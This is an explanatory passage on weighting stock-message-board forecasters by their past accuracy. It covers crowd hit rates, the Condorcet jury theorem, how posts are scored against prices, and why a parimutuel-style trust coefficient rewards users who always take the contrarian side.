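# Weighting Online Forecasters by Past Accuracy to Predict Short-Term Price Direction

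## Crowd price calls and the case for weighting them

Every trading day, people on stock message boards and microblogs (sites for short public posts) predict whether particular shares will go up or down. The simplest way to turn these predictions into a forecast is to go with the majority. Weighting by past accuracy gives more influence to people whose earlier predictions were more accurate. The forecast usually covers only the direction of the price, and usually for the next trading day.

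Each forecast is a directional call, which is a dated statement by one user that a given price will rise (a bullish call) or fall (a bearish call) over some period. "Bank Mellat will close higher tomorrow" is a directional call, but "Bank Mellat is a well-run bank" isn't, because no price could prove it wrong. The horizon is the time between a call and the price used to judge it. Posts often leave the horizon out, so the researcher has to choose one, usually one trading day.

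### Where people make calls

On StockTwits, which opened in 2009, users put a dollar sign before a stock's ticker symbol and can tag their own posts "bullish" or "bearish", so nobody has to guess what they meant. *Crowds on Wall Street* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) found tags on only about 10% of the 12.7 million messages posted up to February 2014. The site has since grown to more than 10 million users, according to a company press release (Stocktwits, 2025).

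Sahamyab is a similar Iranian site, with the same two tags and room for longer posts. For *Tehran Stock Exchange Prediction Using Sentiment Analysis of Online Textual Opinions*, Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard (2019) collected Sahamyab comments on three stocks (a carmaker, an oil refinery and a bank) over about three months of 2016. Too few comments had tags, so the researchers labelled thousands more by hand.

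Older message boards, such as Yahoo's, contain free text. A program has to sort each message into categories such as buy, sell or hold, and it gets some wrong.

CAPS, which the American newsletter publisher Motley Fool launched in 2006, requires a more definite prediction. A member picks a stock, says whether it will outperform or underperform the market, and chooses a time frame from a few weeks to more than five years. Because the pick is relative to the market, it can be right even when the price falls. If a stock falls 5% while the market falls 10%, for example, an "outperform" pick is correct. CAPS also combines its members' picks into a star rating for each stock, giving more weight to members with better records. Avery, Chevalier and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The "CAPS" Prediction System and Stock Market Returns*, contrast this with a rival site, Piqqem, which weighted everyone equally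 on the theory that every individual knows something useful about some stocks.

### Measuring a crowd

Suppose 40 users make a call on one stock on one day, 30 of them bullish and 10 bearish. The bullishness index is the bullish calls divided by all the calls:

30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75

Every call has the same weight in this count. If the price rises the next day, 30 of the 40 users were right, and the crowd hit rate for that day is 75%. If the price falls, the hit rate is 25%. Over a longer period, the crowd hit rate is the share of all calls that proved right.

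A user's hit rate is the share of their calls that proved right. A hit rate above 50% does not necessarily show skill. Someone with 11 correct calls out of 20 has a hit rate of 55%, but if the price rose on 12 of those 20 days, the base rate, meaning the share of days on which the price rose, was 60%. A user who called "bullish" every day would then have had a higher hit rate than the first user.

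The base rate matters so much because online crowds lean heavily one way. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard labelled 6,248 comments bullish and 2,125 bearish, an index of about 0.75 for the whole set. On a site like that, a reading of 0.75 on a particular day is normal.

A plain count can also mean either one vote per call or one vote per user, and the two can give very different results. Wang and colleagues found that the most active 20% of StockTwits users wrote 90% of the messages, so counting messages there mostly measures those users' opinions.

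### The jury argument

Why should a count of amateurs be worth anything? The classic answer is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Take an odd number *n* of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that knowing one voter was wrong says nothing about the others. The chance that the majority is right is then

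P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are the correct ones. If *p* is above one half, this chance grows with the size of the crowd and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth: the more tosses, the more likely it is that most of them land the right way. The bias can be tiny.

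| Number of voters | Each right 49% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 55% |
| 101 | 42% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 98% | almost 100% |

Together, then, ten thousand people who are each barely better than a coin make a very accurate forecaster. But as the 49% column shows, when voters are slightly worse than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the crowd grows. At exactly 50%, a crowd of any size stays at 50%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews extensions of the theorem in which voters differ in accuracy and a very large crowd is still almost certain to be right, as long as its members are independent and their average accuracy is above one half. In a crowd of limited size, though, adding much weaker voters can make the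 majority less accurate.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If 601 of 1,001 users repeat the same newsletter, and the newsletter is right 55% of the time, those 601 form a majority, so the crowd always agrees with the newsletter and is right 55% of the time, the same as a single subscriber. Adding more subscribers would not make the crowd more accurate.

Milder dependence also does a lot of damage. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 1,000 users' calls is about as noisy as the average of 10 independent ones. (The formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation.)

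Users who read the same earnings report will tend to be wrong on the same days, even if they never interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an enormous group can do no better than the evidence its members share. On a message board, where users do interact, someone who sees twenty bullish posts may reasonably drop a private doubt and add another, which then looks like new evidence to the next reader.

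*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority makes the fewest errors of any rule when voters are independent, equally accurate and better than chance, and the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand. This supports counting every vote equally, but it depends on voters being equally accurate. If some users are more accurate than others and can be identified, a rule that gives their votes more weight can make fewer errors.

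### How plain counts have done

Crowds have a poor record of predicting prices one day ahead. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard summarise the early message-board research. In 2004, Werner Antweiler and Murray Frank found that message activity, measured across 1.5 million messages about 45 companies, was associated with heavy trading and volatile prices but only slightly with the next day's price. In 2007, Das and Chen found no significant link between mood and price for individual stocks, but did find one for a group of stocks taken together.

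Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Unleashing Expert Opinion from Social Media for Stock Prediction*, using StockTwits posts from 2017 to 2023. They looked only at cases of clear consensus, where a stock drew more than 30 posts in one day and more than 85% of them took the same side. The dominant side matched the stock's direction 47.63% of the time over the next day, 46.99% over three days and 47.01% over seven days.

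Betting against the crowd would have been right at most 52.37% of the time, and trading costs would have reduced any profit. The crowd's low accuracy may not mean that it was misled. If those stocks happened to rise on only 47% of those days, a crowd that was nearly always bullish would score about 47% even if it knew nothing about where prices were heading.

Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result on the site's earlier years. They scored each message's mood and the later price move as +1 or −1, then computed the correlation between the two. For StockTwits it was close to zero and at times negative. The highest correlation they found on either StockTwits or the article site SeekingAlpha was 0.05, which they translate into about 53% accuracy. Their program classified the mood of untagged messages correctly only about 76% of the time, and errors at that rate would cut a true correlation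 roughly in half. Even doubled, though, the correlations would still be weak.

They also tried a strategy of holding the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, when the site's overall mood was positive and selling when it turned negative. The mood was almost never negative, so the strategy's returns were indistinguishable from those of simply holding the index.

*Expert Stock Picker* (Hill and Ready-Campbell, 2011) scored CAPS members' picks from 2007 and 2008 by whether the stock rose or fell the next day, and the average member was right 49.1% of the time. This figure averages members' hit rates, so a member with one pick counts as much as a member with thousands. The next-day test is also harsh, because members were predicting performance against the market over weeks or years.

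And a crowd this bullish would score below 50% in a weak market with no help from bad judgment. If a share *b* of calls is bullish and the base rate is *r*, calls made with no knowledge at all will be right with probability

b · r + (1 − b) · (1 − r).

About 81% of CAPS picks in those years were positive (*b* = 0.81), so a base rate of 48.5% is enough to produce a hit rate of 49.1%. We would therefore expect this hit rate from people with no next-day skill, and it can't show whether they had other kinds of skill.

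There is good evidence that they did. Hill and Ready-Campbell let the whole CAPS crowd choose a portfolio for June to December 2008, and it lost 23.2% while the S&P 500 lost 35.5%. That result comes from one portfolio during one crash. A later version of *The “CAPS” Prediction System and Stock Market Returns* (Avery, Chevalier and Zeckhauser, 2015) covers more data, about five million picks made between November 2006 and the end of 2011.

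They counted all picks equally, treating each as live for three months. Every trading day, they calculated the share of each stock's live picks that were positive and sorted the stocks into fifths by that share. Over the five years, the most favoured fifth gained 41.0% and the least favoured fifth lost 29.8%. Buying the first group and shorting the second (selling borrowed shares, to profit if they fall) returned over 12% a year, even after adjustment for market movements and for the known tendencies of small, cheap and recently rising stocks. Before that adjustment, the gap between the two groups was 33 percentage points in 2007 but less than 2 in 2010.

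Nearly all of the information was in the negative picks. Stocks with a positive pick returned −0.11% on average over the next three months, close to the 0.16% for comparable stocks bought at the same times. Stocks with a negative pick returned −2.09%. When Avery and colleagues ranked stocks by their number of positive picks alone, the difference between the top and bottom fifths nearly disappeared, but it remained intact when they used only negative picks. They suggest that bad news is harder and costlier to trade on, so prices may be slower to absorb it. Negative picks were probably also more informative because they were rare, at under a fifth of the total, so members who made them were departing from the site's bullish default.

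These results conflict less than they seem to. The StockTwits tests measured how well the crowd predicted whether a price would rise or fall within days. The CAPS study measured how well the crowd predicted which stocks would outperform others over months, and it corrected for the crowd's general optimism by comparing each stock's index with those of other stocks. A crowd can be useful for comparing stocks over months but fail to predict a price's direction over days. A next-day forecast has to predict direction, and the plain count has been almost no help with that.

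A crowd with an average accuracy near 50% can still include good forecasters. Suppose 900 users are each right 48% of the time and another 101 are each right 58% of the time, all independently. The average is 49%, and a majority vote of the whole crowd is right only about 27% of the time. A majority vote of the 101 alone would be right about 95% of the time. Weighting users by past accuracy aims to capture this kind of gain, though the gain would be much smaller in practice because real users share many of their errors.

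Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard give each user a trust coefficient, a weight based on that user's past calls, while Zhou and colleagues discard most users and follow a select few. Both approaches work only if some users are reliably better than the rest and their records show it in time to act on their next call.

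## Scoring posts as right or wrong calls

To calculate a user's hit rate, researchers turn each post into a row in a table that lists the user, the stock, the time, the direction and the result. They must decide what counts as a call, whose reading of the post to trust, which price move determines whether the call was right, and which posts to leave out. Each of these choices can shift a user's hit rate by several percentage points, which is often at least as large as the skill researchers are trying to detect.

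### What counts as a call

One StockTwits post consists of Apple's ticker symbol and the word "today", with a bullish tag. For *Issues and Perspectives from 10,000 Annotated Financial Social Media Data* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2020), two experts from a bank's treasury read 10,000 tagged posts and agreed on a clear direction in the text of only about 30%. The tag is arguably enough for scoring a user, since it is a dated public statement of direction. Unclear text matters more to someone training a program on tagged posts, because the program may learn that "today" is a bullish word.

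Other tags are harder to interpret. In another post from the same collection, the writer has just sold a stock for a $10,656 profit, promises to be back, and tags the post bullish. Chen and colleagues suggest that this writer may be neutral or even bearish in the short term but bullish in the long term. A next-day score would still treat the post as a short-term bullish call.

Untagged posts need a stricter test. A Tesla post quoted in *Text Mining of Stocktwits Data for Predicting Stock Prices* (2021) says its author is considering selling tomorrow and asks readers to "convince me otherwise". This is only a tentative plan, so a careful scorer would drop it. The study used the stock's price history to label posts. Such labels can help train a program to predict prices from words, but they can't be used to score people, since an author can never be wrong if a post counts as bullish because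 the price then rose.

Posts that name several stocks are also hard to score. Chen and colleagues quote one saying that a rise in a volatility fund should bring the S&P 500 down, so no single label fits both. Wang and colleagues gave every stock in such a post the same label, because the messages were too short to split up. Oh and Sheng (2011), in *Investigating Predictive Power of Stock Micro Blog Sentiment*, kept only posts that named exactly one stock, listed on one of the two main American exchanges, which left 72,221 of roughly 208,000 posts. They later removed neutral posts too, because "hold" can't be right or wrong about direction.

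### The writer's tag or a program's reading

*A User-Centric Analysis of Social Media for Stock Market Prediction* (Bouadjenek, Sanner and Wu, 2022) found tags on only 20–25% of StockTwits posts from 2015 to 2019. The share varies by asset. *SONIC* (2021) reports 28% for Apple and 44% for Bitcoin. To include untagged posts, a researcher needs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

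Where tags exist, they are seldom wrong. The writer's tag matched 97% of the time when both bank experts read a post as bullish, and 82% of the time when both read it as bearish. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) still uses StockTwits tags as the correct labels.

Tags on Yahoo's message boards matched the posts much less often. In *Stock chatter*, Rechenthin, Street and Srinivasan (2013) paid people to read a sample of posts, and the readers agreed with the writer's tag only 44.9% of the time. Most of the mismatches were posts that the readers considered neutral or off-topic, often political arguments or insults. The readers considered only 4.4% of posts tagged "buy" or "strong buy" bearish, and only 2.5% of those tagged "sell" or "strong sell" bullish.

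Classifiers more often mistake a bullish post for a bearish one, or the reverse. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard tested theirs on 183 Tehran comments (97 bearish, 86 bullish) that they had not used to build it, and it classified 77.1% correctly. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The classifier had scored 85.5% in an earlier test on their main set of labelled comments, but that test was probably too easy because they had also used labelled comments from that set to build the classifier's word list.

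Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and a 77% accurate classifier reads all their posts. The user appears to be right when the call was right and the program read it correctly, or when the call was wrong and the program reversed it:

0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.554

Classifier errors make a user who is right 60% of the time appear to be right about 55% of the time. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy, the user's distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 2*a* − 1, which is 0.54 here (*a* = 0.77). The same applies to users who are usually wrong, so a true 40% appears as about 45%. Detecting the same skill then takes about 3.4 times as many calls (1/0.54²) as with perfect labels. With labels that are 96% accurate, roughly the rate at which writers' tags matched the bank experts, the 60% user would appear to be right 59% of the time.

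This calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across users, but a program may misclassify nearly all of a habitually sarcastic user's posts. If it reversed 77% of that user's calls, a forecaster who was right 60% of the time would appear to be right only 45% of the time, and a weighting scheme would give them less weight because of their sarcasm.

A classifier's errors do less damage if it has a neutral category. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Its human readers agreed with one another on 77.1% of tweets, and its classifier matched the human labels on 76.0%. Nearly all the disagreements involved the neutral category, and two readers gave opposite labels, one positive and one negative, to only about 1% of tweets. Mistaking a bullish post for a neutral one removes a call from the user's record but doesn't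 turn a right call into a wrong one. The Tehran classifier had only two categories, so each of its errors reversed a call.

Any accuracy figure also needs a baseline. About 86% of the tags in Chen and colleagues' collection are bullish, so a program that called every post bullish would match about 86% of them. Because tags are so lopsided, Bouadjenek and colleagues compared VADER, a popular word-scoring program, with a rule that always gives the most common label. VADER scored well above 0.8 out of 1 against StockTwits tags, which Bouadjenek and colleagues took as strong agreement.

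Newer language models can label text on a huge scale, and *Wisdom or Whims* applied them to 96 million StockTwits messages. But Zhou and colleagues preferred tags, arguing that a model couldn't process more than 200,000 posts a day in time to trade before the close. Whoever writes the model's prompt also makes judgements about the posts. The prompt in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026), written for a rowdy Reddit forum, states that insults, capital letters and exaggeration are often bullish. That may well be true there, but on an ordinary board the same prompt could lead the model to label angry bearish posts as bullish.

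### Which price move settles it

The usual rule compares two closing prices:

return = (next close − starting close) / starting close

A bullish call is right if the return is positive, and a bearish call is right if it is negative. The choice of starting price can change the result. Suppose a share closes at 100 on Monday. The company reports strong profits before the market opens on Tuesday, and the share opens at 106. At 11:00, with the price at 107, a user writes "this thing is flying" and tags the post bullish. The share closes at 108 on Tuesday and 106 on Wednesday.

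| Starting price | Final price | Return | Score for the bullish call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's close, 100 | Tuesday's close, 108 | +8.0% | Right |
| Price when posted, 107 | Wednesday's close, 106 | −0.9% | Wrong |
| Tuesday's close, 108 | Wednesday's close, 106 | −1.9% | Wrong |

In the top line, the user gets credit for a forecast, although seven of the eight points came before the post. This mistake can make a crowd look skilled, because people tend to praise shares that are already rising. Oh and Sheng cite a 2005 study by Das and colleagues, which found that returns drove the mood on message boards, not the other way round.

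Bouadjenek and colleagues pooled each stock's posts over seven days but measured the price change from the date of the earliest post, so they judged later posts partly on moves that the writers could already have seen. This may explain some of the accuracy they found at short horizons.

Zhou and colleagues avoid it by collecting posts until five minutes before the close and scoring them on the change from that close to the next. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard judge a comment by the direction of the price on the day after it was posted. The Tehran exchange is closed on Thursdays and Fridays, so for a Wednesday comment "the day after" has to mean Saturday.

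Many posts are made when the market is closed. On the Yahoo boards, 84.5% of posts came on trading days, and only about 61% of weekday posts came during trading hours. Rechenthin and colleagues grouped all posts made between one market close and the next. A post from Monday evening joins Tuesday's group and is scored by the price change from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's. Weekend posts join Monday's group, and holiday posts likewise join the next trading day's group.

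This rule is safe but a little unfair. A user who writes "up tomorrow" on Monday evening means Tuesday, but the rule tests Wednesday. Starting from Monday's close would be worse, since companies often publish results just after the market closes, and that price may be out of date by evening. The next opening price is a better starting point if the data include it. Time zones can also cause errors. The Tesla post about selling tomorrow is stamped 23:04 in universal time, which was 19:04 in New York. A July post stamped 19:30 would look like an evening post but would have been written half an hour before the close.

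A horizon of one trading day gives quick results but doesn't suit every user. Bouadjenek and colleagues found that some users' posts were most informative about the next 20 days, while others' were most informative about prices 100 days away or more. A next-day score is as unfair to the second group as it was to CAPS members. With longer horizons, though, successive calls can overlap. Calls made on five consecutive days with a five-day horizon share much of the same price move, so they aren't five separate tests.

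The return can be raw or market-adjusted. A market-adjusted return subtracts the market's return from the stock's, so a bullish call is judged like an "outperform" pick on CAPS. Bouadjenek and colleagues adjusted returns because the market tends to rise over time, so users can be "trivially correct" just by predicting increases.

Scoring calls against raw returns can give very different results from scoring them against returns adjusted for the market's movement. Oh and Sheng trained a model to predict whether the overall call in a day's posts about a stock would prove right over each of the next ten trading days. On hand-labelled posts, the model's average score was 0.84 out of 1 with raw returns but 0.60 after they subtracted the market's movement. The posts all came from one week in May 2010, so one big market move could have decided most of the calls.

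Adjusted returns are better for finding people who can pick stocks. But if the final forecast is whether the price itself will rise, raw returns measure that directly, though the scoring then needs a separate correction for users who almost always make the same call.

Sometimes the price doesn't move. Zhou and colleagues count any call that doesn't match the price move as a miss, so bulls and bears are both wrong on a flat day. Bouadjenek and colleagues class a stock as falling unless it beats the market, so a tie with the market would favour the bears. Leaving flat days out treats both sides alike. A user with 28 right calls, 20 wrong ones and 2 on flat days has a hit rate of 58% if the flat days are left out and 56% if they count as misses.

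### Repeated posts, bots and missing posts

Zhou and colleagues found automated accounts on StockTwits that posted about every 24 seconds, sometimes with thousands of tagged posts about one stock in a day. *Social Media Emotions and Market Behavior* (2024) dropped any message that the same user had posted more than 100 times between 2010 and 2021. This filter catches simple bots but misses those that vary their wording.

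Retweets also repeat calls. *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci et al., 2018) found that 76% of tweets about over-the-counter shares (mostly small companies, traded outside the main exchanges) were retweets, compared with 23% across all the shares studied. Retweeting someone else's call is weak evidence of skill, so it makes sense to credit only the original post.

Zhou and colleagues keep only each user's last post about each stock each day, so a bot that posts a thousand times about a stock in one day has one call, like everyone else. The last post is also the closest in time to the closing price from which they measure the result.

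If a user is bullish at 10:00 and bearish at 15:50, the rule keeps only the bearish call and discards the evidence that the user had mixed views. If the price fell in between, the bearish call may just be a reaction to the fall. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard account for mixed days by scoring each user on the share of that day's comments that were right. Someone with three bullish comments and one bearish comment before a rise gets 0.75 for that day.

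Neither method helps when one person runs several accounts. Rechenthin and colleagues found clusters of usernames such as "madmilken67", "madmilker69" and "madmilker79". Fewer than 7% of users wrote posts that closely resembled other users' posts, but those users produced more than 52% of all messages. Removing suspicious accounts made no discernible difference to the price predictions, although the researchers had only eleven stocks and at most a few months of data.

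Missing posts are harder to deal with because they leave no trace. Yahoo removes abusive posts, but that probably has little to do with whether a forecast was right. Where users can delete their own posts, they have a reason to delete their wrong calls first. Someone with 50 right calls out of 100 who deletes 20 wrong ones is left with 50 out of 80, a hit rate of 62.5%.

Closed accounts have a similar effect if their posts disappear with them. Imagine 1,000 users who guess at random, making 20 calls each. Everyone with eight or fewer right closes their account. The roughly 750 users who remain have an average hit rate of about 55%, although none of them has any skill.

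*StockTwits* (Li, Al Ansari and Kaufman, 2025) presents a record of more than 550 million posts up to 2022, but it can't include posts that disappeared before anyone copied them. When researchers share posts by ID number, as Chen and colleagues did, anyone who looks them up later will find only those still online. The best protection is to save posts as they appear and never revise the archive. A daily archive is practical, since Zhou and colleagues could download a full day of StockTwits posts within a minute using 30 machines in parallel.

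### A scored example

Each post in Li and colleagues' data has an anonymous user ID, the text, the time and any tag. To score the calls, a researcher adds the two prices and the result to each post. The invented example below covers one stock, which closed at 50.00 on Monday, 51.00 on Tuesday and Wednesday, 49.98 on Thursday and 50.98 on Friday. The market closes at 16:00, and later posts count towards the next day. The example includes only tagged posts, keeps only each user's last one of the day, and leaves out flat days.

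| User | Posted | Tag | Starting close | Next close | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mon 10:15 | Bullish | 50.00 | 51.00 | Right |
| A | Wed 11:40 | Bullish | 51.00 | 49.98 | Wrong |
| A | Thu 15:20 | Bullish | 49.98 | 50.98 | Right |
| B | Mon 09:50 | Bullish | – | – | Dropped: later post that day |
| B | Mon 15:45 | Bearish | 50.00 | 51.00 | Wrong |
| B | Wed 14:05 | Bearish | 51.00 | 49.98 | Right |
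| C | Mon 18:30 | Bullish | 51.00 | 51.00 | Dropped: flat |
| C | Wed 12:10 | Bearish | 51.00 | 49.98 | Right |
| C | Thu 10:00 | Bullish | 49.98 | 50.98 | Right |
| D | Mon 13:00 | Bullish | 50.00 | 51.00 | Right |
| D | Wed 17:10 | Bearish | 49.98 | 50.98 | Wrong |
| E | Mon 11:00 | None | – | – | Dropped: no tag |
| E | Wed 15:55 | Bullish | 51.00 | 49.98 | Wrong |
| E | Thu 09:40 | Bearish | 49.98 | 50.98 | Wrong |

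User A has two right calls out of three, B one out of two, C two out of two, D one out of two and E none out of two. Together they have six out of eleven, a crowd hit rate of 55%. Under the timing rules, C gets no credit for the 2% rise on Tuesday that followed C's Monday evening post, and D gets none for the 2% fall on Thursday that followed D's Wednesday evening post.

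## Calculating a trust coefficient relative to the crowd

In the scored example, users B and D each had one right call out of two, so their hit rates are equal. B was right on Wednesday, when two of the four callers were right, and D was right on Monday, when two of the three were. A trust coefficient measured relative to the crowd accounts for the fact that D's right call was a little easier.

### The formula

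Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard introduced their coefficient because users sometimes praise a bad stock or run down a good one for personal reasons. For user *u* and stock *s*, it is

TC(u, s) = (1/N) · Σ [Correct(u, s, i) / Total(u, s, i)] · [Total(s, i) / Correct(s, i)],

summed over the days *i* of the scoring period. Total(u, s, i) is the number of comments the user made about the stock on day *i*, and Correct(u, s, i) is how many of them proved right. Total(s, i) and Correct(s, i) are the same counts for all users together, and N is the number of days.

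The first fraction is the user's hit rate for the day. The other is the crowd hit rate turned upside down, so multiplying by it is the same as dividing by the crowd hit rate:

trust coefficient = average over days of (user's hit rate / crowd hit rate)

In the scored example, B's correct call is worth 1 / 0.5 = 2 and D's is worth 1 / 0.67 = 1.5. B and D each posted on two days, so B averages 1.0 and D averages 0.75. User C, who was right on two days when half the callers were right, averages 2.0.

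Dividing by the crowd's accuracy gives less weight to correct calls that most users also made, since these show little skill. A correct call counts as 1.05 if 95% of comments were right, but as 10 if only 10% were. Dividing also adjusts for which days a user chose to post. A user who is right 60% of the time has a coefficient of 0.8 if they post on days when 75% of the crowd is right, and 1.5 if they post on days when 40% is.

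Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard calculated the coefficients separately for each of their three stocks, using comments from 9 to 30 June 2016. Given the Tehran exchange's Thursday and Friday closures, that is at most 15 trading days. They then used the coefficients as weights in the bullishness index:

weighted index = (sum of bullish users' coefficients) / (sum of bullish users' coefficients + sum of bearish users' coefficients)

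### What a right call is worth

On any day, the average ratio across all comments is 1 if at least one comment was right. Suppose 30 of 40 comments were right. Each right comment is worth 40/30 and each wrong one 0, so the total is 30 × 40/30 = 40, or 1 per comment. If fewer comments were right, each would be worth more, but the total would still be 40. A coefficient of 1 therefore means "about as good as the average comment".

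A correct call therefore scores higher when fewer others made it. On a board that is 75% bullish, a bullish call scores 1.33 if the price rises, and a bearish call scores 4 if the price falls. Wrong calls score 0.

The formula accounts for how hard the day was to predict only when the user is right. A miss affects the score the same way whether nearly everyone else was wrong too or nearly everyone else was right. This is a problem because a user who keeps making unpopular calls gets a large bonus for the hits and no extra penalty for the misses.

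For example, suppose a board is 75% bullish on each of four days, about the same share as in the comments that Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard labelled. The price goes up, down, up, down. One user is always bullish and another is always bearish. A third, the switcher, is bullish, bearish, bullish, bullish, and is right on the first three days.

| Day | Price | Crowd hit rate | Constant bull | Constant bear | Switcher |
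|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 75% | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | Down | 25% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Up | 75% | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Down | 25% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

The switcher was right three times out of four and the constant bear, who predicted a fall every day, was right only twice, yet the bear gets the higher coefficient. The bear also gets three times the weight of the constant bull, although both were right half the time and neither showed any ability to tell days when the price rose from days when it fell.

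How good would a forecaster have to be to catch the bear? Take someone who is right with probability *a* on rising and falling days alike, with half the days rising. The expected coefficient is

0.5 · a · 1.33 + 0.5 · a · 4 = 2.67a,

which reaches 2.0 only when *a* is 75%. That would be an extraordinary hit rate for next-day calls. A user who is right 60% of the time, which would already be very good, gets 1.6. Someone who tosses a coin every day gets 1.33, comfortably above the average comment.

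This is awkward for a measure meant to catch dishonest users. Someone who criticizes a stock every day, perhaps hoping to buy it cheaply, is a constant bear and gets one of the highest possible coefficients on a bullish board.

### A board with no skill at all

Now suppose that everyone on the board is a one-sided poster. A share *b* of them always call bullish, the rest always call bearish, and all of them post every day. If the base rate is *r*, a bull earns 1/*b* on a share *r* of days, and a bear earns 1/(1 − *b*) on the others. Their coefficients are

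bull: r / b  bear: (1 − r) / (1 − b)

The bulls' combined weight is *b* · *r*/*b* = *r*, and the bears' is 1 − *r*. The weighted index is therefore

r / (r + 1 − r) = r,

which is the base rate. With 75 bulls and 25 bears in the four-day example, the bulls' weights add up to 75 × 0.67 = 50 and the bears' to 25 × 2 = 50. The index is 0.50 every day, where the plain count would be 0.75 every day. If the price had risen on 60% of days, the weighted index would be stuck at 0.60.

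Dividing by the crowd hit rate usefully removes the board's lean. A crowd hit rate of 0.50 fairly describes a board where nobody has any skill and the price rises half the time. But even though this is such a board, the coefficients still range from 0.67 to 2.0. A researcher might easily mistake that spread for a difference in ability.

Suppose ten users with some skill join the 75 bulls and 25 bears. The ten always agree with one another and are right 60% of the time, whether the price rises or falls. Over many days, with the price rising on half of them, each of the ten gets a coefficient of about 1.33, and each bear gets about 1.82. The weighted index is then about 0.59 when the ten are bullish and 0.46 when they are bearish. If we read an index above 0.50 as a forecast of a rise, it is right 60% of the time, the same as the ten.

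The plain count contains the same signal. It moves between 0.77 and 0.68 as the ten change sides. It always points up when compared with 0.50, but when compared with its own usual level it is also right 60% of the time. In this case, subtracting the board's normal lean would do everything the coefficients do.

### The same sum in betting and earthquake forecasting

The daily ratio is like the payout from a racecourse betting pool that takes no cut. Each user bets one dollar on "up" or "down", and the winners split the pot equally. If a quarter of the users bet on "down" and the price falls, each winner receives four dollars. The trust coefficient is a user's average daily payout.

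The constant bear's 2.0 is correct as a betting return, because betting "down" at those odds, on a price that falls half the time, would double the bear's money on average. The bear has found, perhaps by accident, an error in the board's general opinion. But a weight is supposed to help predict tomorrow's price, and someone who makes the same call every day can't help with that, even if betting against the other users would be profitable.

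Seismologists have used this kind of score, which they call the parimutuel gambling score, to rank models that give the probability of an earthquake in a given place and period. A model that gives an event the probability *p*, when the average of all the models is *p̄*, scores *p*/*p̄* − 1 if the event happens and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p̄*) − 1 if it doesn't (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021, *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*). If we treat a bullish call as a 100% probability of a rise and a bearish call as 0%, *p̄* is the share of bullish calls and the score is the daily ratio minus 1.

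If the true probability is *p*\*, the expected score is

(p − p̄)(p\* − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

With *p̄* = 0.75 and *p*\* = 0.5, this gives −0.33 for the constant bull and +1.0 for the constant bear. Adding the 1 back gives 0.67 and 2.0, as before. The bear does so well because, when the true probability is below the crowd's average, the expected score keeps rising as *p* falls, so the best forecast is zero. A forecaster who gave the correct probability of 50% every day would get only 1.33, the same as the coin-tosser.

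Serafini and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. A score is "proper" if forecasters do best, on average, by giving the true probability. The parimutuel score is proper when two forecasts compete directly, but with three or more it is improper and favours forecasts that run contrary to the average of the others. The range of wrong forecasts that can beat the true one also widens as more forecasters join, which is a problem for a message board with hundreds of users. Serafini and colleagues advise against using the score to choose between several forecasts.

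Multiplying the ratios instead of averaging them avoids this problem. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who bet the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. After each event, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave the outcome, divided by the probability implied by the market price. The paper shows that wealth then moves between traders exactly as Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, would move credence between them.

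Suppose each call in the four-day example means a 60% chance of being right. It can't mean 100%, because the first wrong call would then reduce a user's wealth to zero. The switcher's probabilities for what happened multiply to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0864. For both the bull and the bear, the product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0576. We divide all three products by the same market probabilities, so these cancel when we compare users. The switcher ends with 1.5 times the wealth of either one-sided poster, and the bear gains nothing from being in the minority.

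### Days when nobody is right, or the user is silent

If nobody is right about a stock on some day, the crowd hit rate and every user's hit rate are zero, so the daily ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. This happens easily on small, bullish boards. If five users post independently, each with a 75% chance of being bullish, and the price rises half the time, they will all be wrong on about 12% of days. With ten users, the figure is about 3%. It also happens whenever the price doesn't move, if the researcher counts a flat day as a miss for everyone.

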